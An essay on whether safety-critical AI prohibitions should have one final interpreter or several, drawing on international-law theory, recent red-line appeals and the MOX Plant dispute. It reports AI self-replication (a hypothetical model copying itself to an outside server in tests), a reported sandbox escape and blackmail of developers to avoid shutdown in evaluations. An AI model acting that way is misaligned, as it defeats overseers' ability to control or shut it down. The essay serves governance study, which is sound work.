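# One interpreter or several for AI prohibitions that guard against catastrophe

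## What is interpretive pluralism, and who interprets AI prohibitions today?

An AI red line is a prohibition on an AI behaviour or use that allows no exceptions for benefit or convenience. Campaigners have proposed red lines against handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, and against AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction, poses as a human, or copies itself without permission. Some of these are also safety-critical prohibitions, meaning that a breach could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. The ban on self-copying is probably safety-critical because it may be impossible to find and delete the copies, but the ban on posing as a human probably isn't, since deceiving a single user wouldn't be catastrophic.

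An interpreter is any body whose reading of an AI prohibition decides what someone may do, such as a court, a regulator, a government, or a company ruling on its own product. Interpretive pluralism is an arrangement in which several interpreters read the same prohibition and none has the final word over the others. The alternative is a final interpreter, whose reading binds all the others.

Interpretive pluralism, as used here, exists where two bodies can each give a ruling that somebody acts on, the rulings conflict, and no third body can make either give way. Having many readers is not enough. Hundreds of judges in one country may read the same statute differently for years, but if a supreme court can end the disagreement, the country has a final interpreter. Five laboratories that test a model and report to one ministry are not an example either, because the ministry decides.

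International lawyers debated such arrangements long before AI. Constitutionalists want international rules ordered in one hierarchy of norms or institutions, while pluralists defend the coexistence of legal orders or interpreters without a final authority. The stakes are higher for safety-critical prohibitions because one wrong permission could be enough to cause a disaster.

### One model, three rulings

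Suppose an international rule forbids deploying a system "able to copy itself to outside computers without human authorisation". A developer wants to release a new model, and everyone accepts the test results (the numbers are hypothetical). Without filters, monitoring or blocks on network access, the model copied its files to an outside server in 12 of 40 attempts. With these safeguards on, it failed in all 400 attempts. Nobody has seen the model copy itself except in tests. Three interpreters now rule on the release.

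| Interpreter | Meaning given to the rule | Evidence that matters | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | What the model can do when nothing restrains it | 12 copies in 40 attempts, safeguards off | Ban |
| B | What the product can do as users receive it | 0 copies in 400 attempts, safeguards on | Allow |
| C | What the system has done in the world | No known occurrence | Allow, until the first occurrence |

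A stresses the word "able", in the sense that a caged lion is able to kill. B stresses "system": the developer is deploying the model together with its filters and monitors, and as far as 400 attempts can show, that combination doesn't copy itself. C's reading fits the English least well, since people are able to do many things they have never done. Still, a court might adopt it if the judges disliked forbidding a product because of a prediction. Other parts of the rule are also unclear. "Human authorisation" might mean a signed decision by the developer, or an instruction from any user who tells an agent to keep itself running.

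Which ruling is mistaken depends on what the drafters feared and on what happens later. If thieves steal the model's files and strip out the safeguards, B and C have made a permissive error by allowing a system or act that the drafters meant to prohibit. If the safeguards would have held for as long as anyone ran the model, A has made a restrictive error by forbidding a safe system. C has a particular problem because it can discover a permissive error only when the event that the rule exists to prevent happens.

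The three rulings must also produce a single outcome, because the developer either releases the model or doesn't. Under an any-permits rule, one interpreter's permission is enough, so the developer can release the model with permission from B or C. Under an all-must-permit rule, one refusal is enough to block the release, so A's refusal blocks it. An any-permits rule can arise in practice without anyone enacting it. If A, B and C each govern a territory, the developer can release the model from B's. A's ban then keeps the product off A's market, but it does nothing to keep a runaway copy off A's computers.

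If the developer moved to B's territory to get that answer, it engaged in forum shopping, which means choosing the interpreter or jurisdiction most likely to give the answer one wants. A floor, which is a common minimum that interpreters may exceed but not go below, would narrow the choice. For instance, all three might agree to test at least with the safeguards on and with skilled attackers trying to break them, and A could still demand more.

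The example also shows how interpreters can make a shared error, a mistake that several of them make together because they rely on the same evidence, method or authority. All three interpreters worked from a single test record. If the testers botched the 400 attempts, B is wrong, and so is every other body that trusted the figure. A fourth interpreter using the same record would be unlikely to catch the mistake.

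### Different rules, different readings, different facts

Regulators who seem to disagree about how to interpret a prohibition are often applying different rules. Texts on self-copying AI, for example, differ in what they prohibit. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society manage, gives a sample prohibition on developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The petition *Say No To Reckless AI*, from the campaign Stop the Race to Replace Humans, states that AI systems "must not be designed so that they can self-replicate", with no exception for copying that a human has authorised. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, describes the red line as "an AI system copying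 or improving itself without human approval".

A model might pick up the skill by accident in training and never use it. The Global Call's wording covers this model because it is capable. The petition's wording arguably doesn't, because nobody designed the model to have the skill. The gloss in the OECD post describes an act, which the model hasn't performed. Three regulators could each read their own text correctly and reach different results. A drafter can settle some questions of interpretation in advance. If the rule includes the words "capable when tested without safeguards", it adopts A's reading explicitly, and B and C have much less room to dispute it.

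A, B and C have the same words and the same data but interpret the words differently. The OECD post describes a method for narrowing this kind of dispute. Policymakers, regulators and experts identify behaviour that is definitely acceptable and behaviour that is definitely unacceptable, then work through cases until the grey area between them is negligible. The post's example of a hard concept is "power-seeking", since a persuasive reply or a request for more computing power might or might not count. It gives self-replication as an easier one because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. That is partly right, because everyone can recognise a copied file. But A and B disagree about the conditions under which to look for copying, and a precise definition of the act doesn't settle that.

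Interpreters can also disagree about facts. Suppose two bodies both follow B's reading and test with the safeguards on. One makes 400 ordinary attempts and sees no copying. The other hires specialists who spend a month looking for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards) and find one that works. The two bodies agree on what "able" means but disagree about whether it describes this system.

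The first body's clean record is weaker than it looks. Zero copies in $n$ independent attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

which for 400 attempts is about 0.75%. Over a million uses that would allow up to some 7,500 copies. Even this bound assumes that real use resembles the test, and the OECD post gives the reason to doubt it: attackers look for jailbreaks deliberately, so bounds on random error are not enough, and developers need systems that hold up against essentially any input.

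A rough way to tell whether two bodies differ over rules, facts or readings is to give both the same text and the same test log. They had different rules if sharing the text ends the conflict, and different facts if sharing the log ends it. Any disagreement that remains is about how to read the text, and only that part concerns interpretive pluralism. A treaty with one agreed wording deals with different rules, and better tests or pooled data deal with different facts. A final interpreter can settle how to read the text, but it has no special ability to find out whether a jailbreak exists.

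In practice, readings can be hard to distinguish from views about proof, and C's demand for an actual occurrence is the difficult case here. It is still a reading, because C would make the same demand whatever the test log contained.

### Who reads the prohibitions now

AI prohibitions have many interpreters today, though nobody designed it that way. Regulators and courts interpret the prohibitions in their own jurisdictions, such as the EU's ban on social scoring or the separate rules of American states. Governments interpret international commitments for themselves. All 193 member states of UNESCO adopted a recommendation in 2021 that calls for prohibiting AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, and in 2024 the heads of state of the US and China agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The Global Call's organisers cite both as existing red lines. Neither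 commitment created a court to rule on whether a government has interpreted it correctly.

Companies also interpret prohibitions, and are usually the first to do so. OpenAI, for example, applies its own thresholds to its own models when it decides whether to halt development. A company's interpretation can bind even a state that is its customer. The Global Call's organisers recount that early in 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War.

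The OECD post would require developers to prove in advance that a system will stay within a red line. It acknowledges that they probably cannot do this for many systems built on current language models. Somebody would also have to judge whether the proof is sufficient. The post leaves policymakers, regulators and experts to draw the boundaries, and ranks none of them above the others. The Global Call's organisers say that "There is no single global authority for AI".

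### What the appeals of 2025 and 2026 ask for

Since September 2025, five international appeals have asked governments to fill some of that gap. The Global Call, issued on 22 September, was the first and is the most ambitious. Its signatories want governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign wants any later treaty to rest on a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent body set up by the parties to oversee implementation. However, it endorses no particular red line and leaves the definitions to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues".

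Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, used the same vocabulary on 7 September 2026, when he told the Human Rights Council that countries hosting AI and those in its supply chains should at a minimum unite around "agreed red lines" (Farge, 2026, *UN rights chief warns AI could pose existential threat*, Reuters). A week later he wrote to countries and AI developers (*UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI*, 2026, The New Indian Express). According to The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI*, he wanted companies to strengthen automated monitoring of their models, share what they learn from safety incidents, and adopt agreed safety standards with independent monitoring inside the firm.

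Türk also came closer to stating a test than the other appeals did. He considers AI too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid shutdown. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* that both have precedents, since an OpenAI model had broken out of a sandbox in July and blackmail had appeared in published evaluations from more than one laboratory. Türk did not name a system for either example. If his statement were treated as a rule, interpreters could immediately disagree over whether blackmail in a staged evaluation is enough to condemn a model or whether there must be a real developer and a real threat.

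The three later appeals focus more on evaluation than on prohibitions. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. It calls on companies to accept mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

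The Paris Call, issued on 9 November at Emmanuel Macron's meeting of governments and companies, contains firmer promises. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) lists a common framework for evaluating models, including for loss of control, a public repository for non-sensitive results, and early warning of serious incidents. Developers promised access for qualified independent experts and mechanisms for interrupting their systems. Governments promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including across borders.

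On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, by calling on states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". The framework would include common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit's separate Call to Action urges more investment in AI capacity in the Global South.

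Nearly all of these mechanisms are for finding facts. Verification bodies, shared incident reports and public repositories would help two regulators who disagree about whether a jailbreak exists, but they would help A and B much less. They could indirectly matter more, because a common evaluation framework has to specify whether testers switch the safeguards off. If governments then treat the result as decisive, the engineers who wrote the protocol have chosen between A's reading and B's, possibly without noticing that they were interpreting a prohibition.

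The appeals barely address who has final authority to interpret the prohibitions. The Global Call's organisers want a treaty to harmonise rules, national governments to turn it into domestic law, and an international technical body to verify compliance. Each government could then interpret its own version of the text, and the proposal doesn't settle whether the technical body's interpretation would override theirs. The institution in the Finnish-Norwegian Call would bring states together once a model had crossed a threshold, so someone would first have to decide that it had.

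The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands, states that no state, company or international organisation "can solely manage all these risks". The signatories could share the work of managing risks and still appoint one final interpreter of the rules, so the statement does not commit them to interpretive pluralism, although it sounds pluralist. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, went further after the meeting and stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

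In Bridgetown, the host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. According to allAfrica, she said this should be a condition of sale. Every purchasing state would then be an interpreter with a veto at home but no say over what the same model does in other countries.

### Signatures and legal force

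More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations, rather than states, have signed the Global Call. The Finnish-Norwegian Call had the backing of 22 leaders at its launch, including the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore and the president of the European Commission. Hindustan Times (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing.

France then led the Paris Call. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) lists its first signatories as the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, four civil-society organisations, and executives of ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting but were not on that list. In his video message to Bridgetown two weeks later, Macron put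 the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, and argued that accepting the principles should be a condition of market access.

By 24 November 2026, none of the appeals had led to a binding agreement. Hindustan Times observed that the Finnish-Norwegian Call creates no agency and sets no thresholds. According to Libnanews, the French presidency's communiqué on the Paris Call gave neither a timetable nor sanctions. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, which helps run the Global Call, complained that the Paris Call lacks teeth. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a binding treaty, but it opened for signature in 2024, before any of these appeals, and is deliberately neutral about particular technologies.

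Xinhua reported that Guterres asked states to develop his framework within a year. If they keep to that schedule, they will finish about eleven months after the deadline in the Global Call.

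## Why do constitutionalists want one final interpreter?

The appeals of 2025 and 2026 did not settle who would have the final say on what an AI prohibition means. Constitutionalists think someone should. They developed their arguments with national constitutions and international courts in mind, well before anyone proposed an AI red line, and some of those arguments apply to catastrophic risks much better than others.

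### Hierarchies of norms and of institutions

Some constitutionalists want a hierarchy of norms, in which certain rules override others no matter who applies them. International law already has a limited hierarchy, in which no treaty can authorise genocide and obligations under the UN Charter prevail over those under other agreements. An AI treaty could likewise provide that a ban on self-copying systems overrides any trade agreement. The three interpreters in the earlier example could all accept that clause and still disagree about the word "able", because ranking a rule above others doesn't settle its meaning. A wanted to test the model without its safeguards, B wanted to test it with them, and C wanted to wait for a real occurrence.

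Other constitutionalists want a hierarchy of institutions in which one body's rulings bind the rest, as the US Supreme Court's rulings bind lower courts. Only such a hierarchy has a final interpreter, which could tell B and C that A's reading is the law.

A looser constitutional outlook values common principles and orderly argument between courts but doesn't rank any court above the others. Peters (2017), in *The refinement of international law*, describes techniques courts and tribunals have developed to coordinate different fields of international law, and suggests that one could see their use as "procedural constitutionalization". Under this outlook, A, B and C would study one another's reasoning and perhaps come closer to agreement, but none would have to defer to another.

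Peters also gives two reasons why a better treaty may not remove the need for an interpreter. Negotiators who can't agree often leave the text vague on purpose, so whoever applies it has to resolve the disagreement. And even if the text is coherent, bodies that apply it independently can interpret it inconsistently, because many conflicts appear only in concrete cases.

### The settlement argument

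The most developed case for a final interpreter comes from American constitutional law. In *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958), the Supreme Court told Arkansas officials who were resisting school desegregation that its reading of the Constitution bound them. Many scholars and officials came to think the court had claimed too much. Alexander and Schauer defended the claim without qualification in *On Extrajudicial Constitutional Interpretation* (1997) and answered their critics in *Defending Judicial Supremacy* (2000).

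1. People disagree about what ought to be done. A central function of law is to give them an answer that they can act on while they go on disagreeing.
2. An answer can do this only if it binds people who think it is wrong.
3. Legal texts are often unclear, so the original disagreement returns as a disagreement about what the text means.
4. If every official may act on their own reading, the text hasn't settled the matter.
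5. One interpreter's reading must therefore bind the others, even when they think it is mistaken.

Anyone who accepts the second step has accepted most of the argument. Officials obey constitutional rules that they consider mistaken, such as the limit on presidential terms, and Alexander and Schauer ask them to also obey readings of those rules that they consider mistaken. Officials can still criticize these readings openly, just as a driver can obey a speed limit of 55 while condemning any limit below 70.

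Almost any settled reading of an AI prohibition would make planning easier. While A, B and C disagree, a developer doesn't know whether to test with the safeguards on or off, and a safety team can't tell which result would stop a release.

A settled answer can still be wrong. Alexander and Schauer quote Justice Brandeis, who held that "in most matters" settling a rule is more important than settling it correctly. The classic example is which side of the road to drive on, where either answer is safe as long as everyone follows the same one. But agreeing on a meaning of "able" doesn't make that meaning safe. If thieves are likely to steal the model's files and strip out the safeguards, B's reading is dangerous, and it becomes more dangerous as more regulators follow it.

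Alexander and Schauer argue that deference is typically worthwhile if people who treat rulings as conclusive end up with a better balance of errors over time than they would by judging each case themselves. That test suits a court that decides thousands of ordinary disputes. For safety-critical prohibitions, the size of an error matters as well as its frequency, and Alexander and Schauer make a similar point about measuring a court's stability. For most purposes, they say, household current that varies between 108 and 112 volts is steadier than current that stays within a tenth of a volt of 110 for six days and jumps to 62 or 154 on the seventh. They use the comparison to defend the Supreme Court, whose changes of mind they think may be frequent but small. A final interpreter of AI prohibitions could resemble the second supply, because its errors might be rare but would apply everywhere at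 once.

They also want a way to correct mistakes, and tentatively favour letting the Supreme Court overrule a precedent that is both legally wrong and harmful. This would work if a body wrongly banned a safe AI model, because it could lift the ban the next year. But if it wrongly permitted a dangerous model, the correction might come too late if the model had already copied itself to computers that nobody can find. The settlement argument is therefore much stronger for a final power to refuse than for a final power to permit.

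Anyone who accepts the need for settlement still has to decide which body should provide it. Alexander and Schauer chose the Supreme Court because it is relatively insulated from politics, its members serve for life, it tends to follow precedent and it cannot set its own agenda. They concede that whether these features make it more stable than Congress is partly an empirical question. A new international AI body would have no precedents to follow, and its members would probably serve fixed terms and be removable by governments.

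### Equal treatment and forum shopping

Suppose two developers build identical models with identical safeguards, one in A's territory and the other in B's. If A bans the first model and B allows the second, the developer under A's rule has a fair complaint. A final interpreter would give both developers the same answer. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, offer some evidence that a central institution can entrench equal treatment. Their example is the World Trade Organization (WTO), under which the principle that each member must treat all the others equally has become fundamental to international trade.

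But equality is the weakest constitutionalist argument when a prohibition is safety-critical. If the final interpreter adopted B's reading, it would treat the two developers equally, but both could release a dangerous model.

Unequal treatment also gives the first developer a reason to move to B's territory. If enough developers move, A may relax its reading to keep the industry, and the most permissive interpreter then sets the standard for everyone. A final interpreter removes any gain from moving that comes from a different reading of the rule, but a developer could still look for a country whose inspectors are few or incompetent.

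States shop for forums too. Cihon and colleagues recount that when the UN's trade and development conference tried to deal with intellectual property in trade, developed countries resisted and pushed the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. Forum shopping can also make a prohibition stricter. Campaigners left a slow forum and obtained the Ottawa Treaty, which bans landmines, and frustrated campaigners against autonomous weapons have threatened to do the same. Changing forums works less well for a rule that needs universal compliance, because a strict new treaty doesn't bind the states that stay outside it.

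### Protecting weaker states

Benvenisti and Downs (2007), in *The Empire's New Clothes*, argue that having several forums usually works against small states, even though a small state could look for a sympathetic one. They describe fragmentation, the growth of international institutions with overlapping powers, as partly an accident and partly a strategy by which powerful states keep control.

Benvenisti and Downs argue that weaker states lose bargaining power under a system of narrow treaties because they have diverse interests and need to trade votes across subjects. A country that cares about fishing might support its neighbour on medicines in return for help later. Such deals require a forum that handles many subjects, which narrow treaties rarely provide. Powerful states can also threaten to leave a forum that displeases them, and the same threat from a weaker state has less effect.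 A piecemeal system also looks as if nobody designed it, so it is hard to hold anyone responsible for the results.

Benvenisti and Downs identify four strategies of powerful states, above all the United States. These states prefer narrow agreements to broad ones, negotiate at one-off or infrequent meetings, avoid creating independent courts and bureaucracies, and move to another forum when the existing one becomes too responsive to weaker states. A paper on trade disputes published by the Third World Network similarly concludes that weaker states probably make themselves worse off by agreeing to let a stronger partner choose the forum.

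Most of this concerns the number of treaties rather than the number of interpreters of one treaty, but the threat to leave and the dislike of independent courts carry over to AI prohibitions. A state with large AI companies that found A's reading inconvenient could sponsor a new technical body that read the rule as B does.

Peters doubts whether Benvenisti and Downs have shown a strategic pattern beyond their examples, but credits them with drawing attention to the politics behind a seemingly technical debate. A single institution could also serve powerful states. Cihon and colleagues note that the United States expressly supported the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which may simply have institutionalized its power. A final interpreter would protect weaker states only if they had a real say in who sat on it and could bring cases to it.

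### The warnings of the judges and the 2006 report

International courts multiplied in the 1990s, and some judges feared that these courts would interpret the same general rules differently. Stephen Schwebel, then president of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), raised the problem at the UN General Assembly in 1999. He suggested letting other international tribunals ask the ICJ for advisory opinions on questions that mattered to the unity of international law. His successor, Gilbert Guillaume, repeated the concern in a 2001 speech to the Assembly. Peters treats that speech as the most prominent expression of the concern.

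Constitutionalists could point to a real case of two international courts disagreeing with no higher court to settle the disagreement. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for abuses by the Nicaraguan rebels it supported, because it had not had effective control of the operations. In 1999 the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered that test too strict for organised armed groups and held that overall control was enough.

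Koskenniemi and Leino interpreted the presidents' anxiety as worry about losing their court's privileged role, and pointed out that international law had never had a clear hierarchy of norms or institutions. The presidents' warning could still be correct even if it was self-interested. But Schwebel's remedy was weaker than his diagnosis might suggest. He proposed advisory opinions, which don't bind anyone, so the court would have been a respected adviser rather than the final interpreter.

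The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing and codifying international law, took up the subject in 2000. Its study group finished in 2006 with a report finalised by Martti Koskenniemi, one of the critics just mentioned. The report relied mainly on techniques that lawyers already used. A specific rule usually displaces a general one, a later treaty can displace an earlier one between the same parties, and an interpreter should read a treaty in light of the parties' other obligations, so that they are all compatible where possible. The report also recognised that a few norms, including the UN Charter's obligations, rank above ordinary treaties.

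The study group deliberately left aside the question of which institution should decide, which it thought institutions could best handle themselves, and it did not rank courts. Constitutionalists can therefore cite its report to support a thin hierarchy of norms but not a final interpreter. Because the group didn't investigate whether rival interpreters are harmless, pluralists can't cite the report as proof that they are. The group's techniques would give A, B and C only limited help, since most of the techniques reconcile two different rules and these three disagree about one word in one rule.

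### One nuclear plant, four forums

The MOX Plant dispute shows the problems overlapping forums can cause when a case concerns a hazardous installation. The plant, at Sellafield on the English coast of the Irish Sea, made fuel from recycled nuclear material. Ireland feared pollution, and between 2001 and 2008 the dispute came before forums under three legal regimes: a regional treaty on the marine environment, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and European Community law.

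Britain had published two consultants' reports on the plant's economic justification without the passages it considered commercially sensitive. On 15 June 2001 Ireland began an arbitration to obtain those passages under the OSPAR Convention, which protects the north-east Atlantic. On 25 October it began a second arbitration, about the pollution itself, under the law of the sea convention. The arbitrators in the second case had not yet taken office, so Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg to prevent the plant from opening on 20 December.

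| Date | Forum | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2001 | Law of the sea tribunal, Hamburg | Refused to stop the plant, ordered the two states to cooperate |
| 24 June 2003 | Arbitrators under the law of the sea convention | Suspended the pollution case |
| 2 July 2003 | Arbitrators under the OSPAR Convention | Rejected Ireland's claim to the missing passages |
| 30 May 2006 | European Court of Justice | Ruled that Ireland had breached Community law by starting the pollution case |
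| 6 June 2008 | Arbitrators under the law of the sea convention | Closed the pollution case |

edie's *Ireland fails in attempt to prevent Sellafield MOX plant opening* reported that the Hamburg judges did not find the situation urgent enough to justify stopping the plant in the short period before the arbitrators took over. They did require both governments to exchange information about risks. They also accepted that similar words in different treaties might mean different things, because each treaty has its own context and purpose.

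The arbitrators in the pollution case held two weeks of hearings in June 2003, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *MOX Plant Case Arbitral Tribunal Issues Order* (2003). Britain asked them to rule that they lacked jurisdiction, the Solicitor-General told Parliament (Hansard, *HC Deb 19 June 2003 vol 407 cc380-1W*, 2003). They suspended the case because the European Community might have exclusive competence over some or all of it. Eight days later Ireland lost the information case. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *OSPAR Arbitration (Ireland v. United Kingdom)* records that the missing passages fell into 14 categories, and the tribunal held that none of them could plausibly count as information on the state of the sea. One of the three arbitrators dissented.

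The European Commission then sued Ireland, and the European Court of Justice held that Ireland had breached its treaty obligations by taking Britain to arbitration (edie's *Commission v Ireland (Case C-459/03)* lists the articles breached). Ireland withdrew the pollution case on 15 February 2007. The arbitrators closed it sixteen months later and followed the usual practice between states on costs, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *MOX Plant Arbitral Tribunal Issues Order No. 6 Terminating Proceedings* (2008).

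The pollution case lasted more than six and a half years, and the arbitrators never decided whether the plant's discharges were lawful. Constitutionalists can reasonably blame the lack of an agreed forum. But the case ended because the European court successfully claimed exclusive authority to hear the dispute, and that court did not decide whether the plant was safe. A body with the last word on AI prohibitions can likewise settle who hears a case without settling whether the AI is safe.

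By the test in the previous section, this dispute was also mostly about different rules, since each treaty had its own text. It came closest to interpretive pluralism on the question of who could hear the pollution case, but the arbitrators avoided a clash by waiting, and the plant was free to operate while they did. If the plant had posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the refusal to stop it in December 2001 would have mattered more than anything the later forums decided. For a safety-critical prohibition, a final interpreter that takes years to rule is of little use unless somebody can halt the act while it deliberates.

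### The case for centralising AI governance

In 2020, Cihon and colleagues applied the history of international institutions to AI. A Franco-Canadian proposal for an international AI panel had just failed at the G7 and moved to the OECD. There were still few concrete proposals to assess, so they weighed centralisation in the abstract, defining it as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues.

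They find that a central body has advantages in political power and efficiency. The WTO became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Without a central authority, institutions can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons for decades even though they are potent greenhouse gases. A central body would also spare poor countries and civil society the cost of attending many meetings, and it would keep institutions from competing for scarce machine-learning experts.

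They warn at least as strongly that central institutions are slow to create. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Negotiations also slow down as more parties join. In 1947, 19 countries needed 8 months to cut tariffs by 26%, while a later round among 125 parties needed 91 months to cut them by 38%. By comparison, the Global Call gave governments about 15 months to agree on AI red lines.

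Cihon and colleagues also expect central bodies to be brittle. A single institution gives lobbyists a single target, and they cite undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic as an example. An institution may also fail to adapt when the problem changes, yet survive and block better efforts. They conclude that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. They recommend giving a central body a small, coherent set of issues and using sunset clauses or periodic renegotiation to keep it adaptable.

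One argument for decentralisation fails for many safety-critical prohibitions. The argument is that a decentralised system would fail as badly as a central one only if all its institutions broke down at the same time. This is true if every institution must approve a release. But if approval from any one institution is enough, a single captured or careless interpreter can let a dangerous model out, however well the others perform.

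Centralisation in their sense also differs from having a final interpreter. A large agency could run inspections and share test results while each government kept its own interpretation of the rules, and a small court could issue binding interpretations and do nothing else. The savings on meetings and experts are mostly a reason to have the agency, while the danger that one failure spreads everywhere applies especially to the court.

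Cihon and colleagues expected fragmentation to persist for the time being, and proposed monitoring whether AI institutions contradicted one another and whether they coordinated and filled gaps without central direction. By that measure, the appeals of 2025 and 2026 show some coordination on testing but don't settle who has final authority.

### Final for whom?

A final interpreter settles disputes only among people who accept it as final. Alexander and Schauer concede this and illustrate it with a joke. They wrote and signed a constitution that made them its supreme interpreters and took effect when their article announced it. It met all its own conditions for validity but had no authority, because no one accepted it.

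Constitutionalists reply that people can accept a final interpreter's authority even when many of them disagree with its rulings. Americans widely criticised the Supreme Court's ruling against school prayer, but few denied the court's authority. That reply is convincing within a country that has long obeyed its court. Ireland also gave way in the MOX dispute, but it had joined the European Community and agreed to its court's jurisdiction. The same judgment would not have bound a state outside the Community.

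Cihon and colleagues observe that the states leading in AI may be among those most averse to global regulation, and that a central body will probably have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Suppose every state accepted A as the final interpreter except the one where the developer works. A's ban would not bind that developer, and its government could still permit the release. A copy that escaped could then reach computers in all the states that had agreed to obey A.

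Even officials within the system may not always accept a final ruling. Alexander and Schauer argue that a court may be right to demand obedience while an official is morally right to disobey, and they think this could have been true of Abraham Lincoln and the Supreme Court's pro-slavery ruling in *Dred Scott*. A regulator who believed the final interpreter's permission would lead to catastrophe could also claim to be morally right to disobey.

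## What do pluralists say several interpreters achieve?

Pluralists start from the premise that few people would accept a single final interpreter across borders. Nico Krisch, a German international lawyer, has made the fullest case for pluralism. In *The case for pluralism in postnational law*, he compares pluralism with the constitution the world could realistically get, not the one constitutionalists would design. He concludes only that pluralism may be the least problematic of several flawed options.

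He uses "postnational law" to mean the national, regional and international rules that now govern the same matters, such as trade in genetically modified food. He takes three arguments from earlier writers, about adaptation, contestation, and checks and balances. He then adds an argument from public autonomy, which he thinks has to provide most of the justification.

### Radical and constitutional pluralism

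Krisch starts from the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick's work on the European Union. An EU judge traced all authority back to the EU treaties, while a German judge traced it back to the German constitution. Each position made sense on its own terms, and there was no third set of rules for deciding who was right. Krisch defends this version of pluralism, which he calls systemic and MacCormick called radical. MacCormick later retreated from it because he worried about conflicts between the courts, and he placed EU law and national constitutions side by side under international law.

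Constitutional pluralists also reject a single hierarchy, but they want rival authorities to share principles for handling conflict. Shaffer (2012), in *A Transnational Take on Krisch's Pluralist Postnational Law*, counts Neil Walker and Mattias Kumm among them. Kumm's principles include due process, democracy and subsidiarity (leaving decisions to the lowest level that can handle them). He accepts that some disputes may stay open for a long time. Krisch thinks this is a softer form of constitutionalism, since common rules still contain the conflict.

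The interpreters A, B and C from the earlier example are closer to Kumm's account than to Krisch's, because all three read one text. Krisch draws the same distinction in reply to Daniel Halberstam, who had argued that Congress, the president and the Supreme Court compete to interpret the US Constitution. Krisch answers that they are at least arguing about the same document. The AI example would become radical pluralism if B's courts held that their own constitution overrode the ban, whatever "able" meant. Krisch is defending a looser arrangement than an AI treaty with several interpreters would create, so not all of his arguments apply to such a treaty.

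### Adaptation

Krisch holds that social and political relations change faster beyond the state than inside most states, so rules written today may soon be obsolete or even harmful. His example is the equal representation of states in the US Senate, which was tolerable in the late eighteenth century, when the states' populations differed much less. The differences have since grown enormously, but the rule is so hard to change that nobody expects it to. If legal orders leave the relations between them unsettled, politicians and judges can renegotiate those relations without amending a constitution.

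He also argues, following Charles Sabel, that networks of equal bodies with revisable rules can learn from everyone's experience and respond more easily when circumstances or knowledge change. Sabel's claim is most convincing where regulators differ widely, know little for certain and face rapid change, which fairly describes AI regulation.

The argument assumes that people will notice a mistake while they can still reverse it, but they may not have that chance if a model escapes.

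Krisch concedes that flexible rules improve only when the people revising them respond to reasons and share what they know, and that rigid rules may be better when change goes in the wrong direction. A could relax its reading under commercial pressure as easily as B could tighten its own. It is also unclear why adaptation should require several interpreters. The Senate is rigid because its rules are hard to amend, and a single AI regulator with the power to revise its tests every year wouldn't have that problem.

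### Contestation

The argument from contestation is more pessimistic, because its premise is that powerful people write constitutions and protect their own position in them. Krisch cites Ran Hirschl, who compared countries where courts had recently gained the power to review legislation and interpreted the reforms as attempts by elites to lock in their privileges. The most powerful states would likewise dominate the drafting of any global constitution. When several legal orders coexist, a group that loses in one can use another to challenge the result.

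Some pluralists take this only as a reason for the world to postpone a constitution until military and economic power matter less in drafting it. Others think no consensus in a divided world will ever be neutral, so people will always need somewhere else to appeal. Krisch is cautious about how much pluralism helps such people. He cites Balakrishnan Rajagopal's work on Indian activists, who gained more options from the variety of legal orders but found that a victory in one didn't necessarily carry over to the others. He concludes that pluralism is more useful when the inequality behind a possible constitution is greater, so it is probably useful at the global level.

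Benvenisti and Downs drew the opposite conclusion from the same inequality because they think fragmentation lets powerful states choose the forums that suit them. According to Shaffer, Krisch replies that fragmentation may favour powerful states at first, but that groups initially shut out gain influence as they become more involved.

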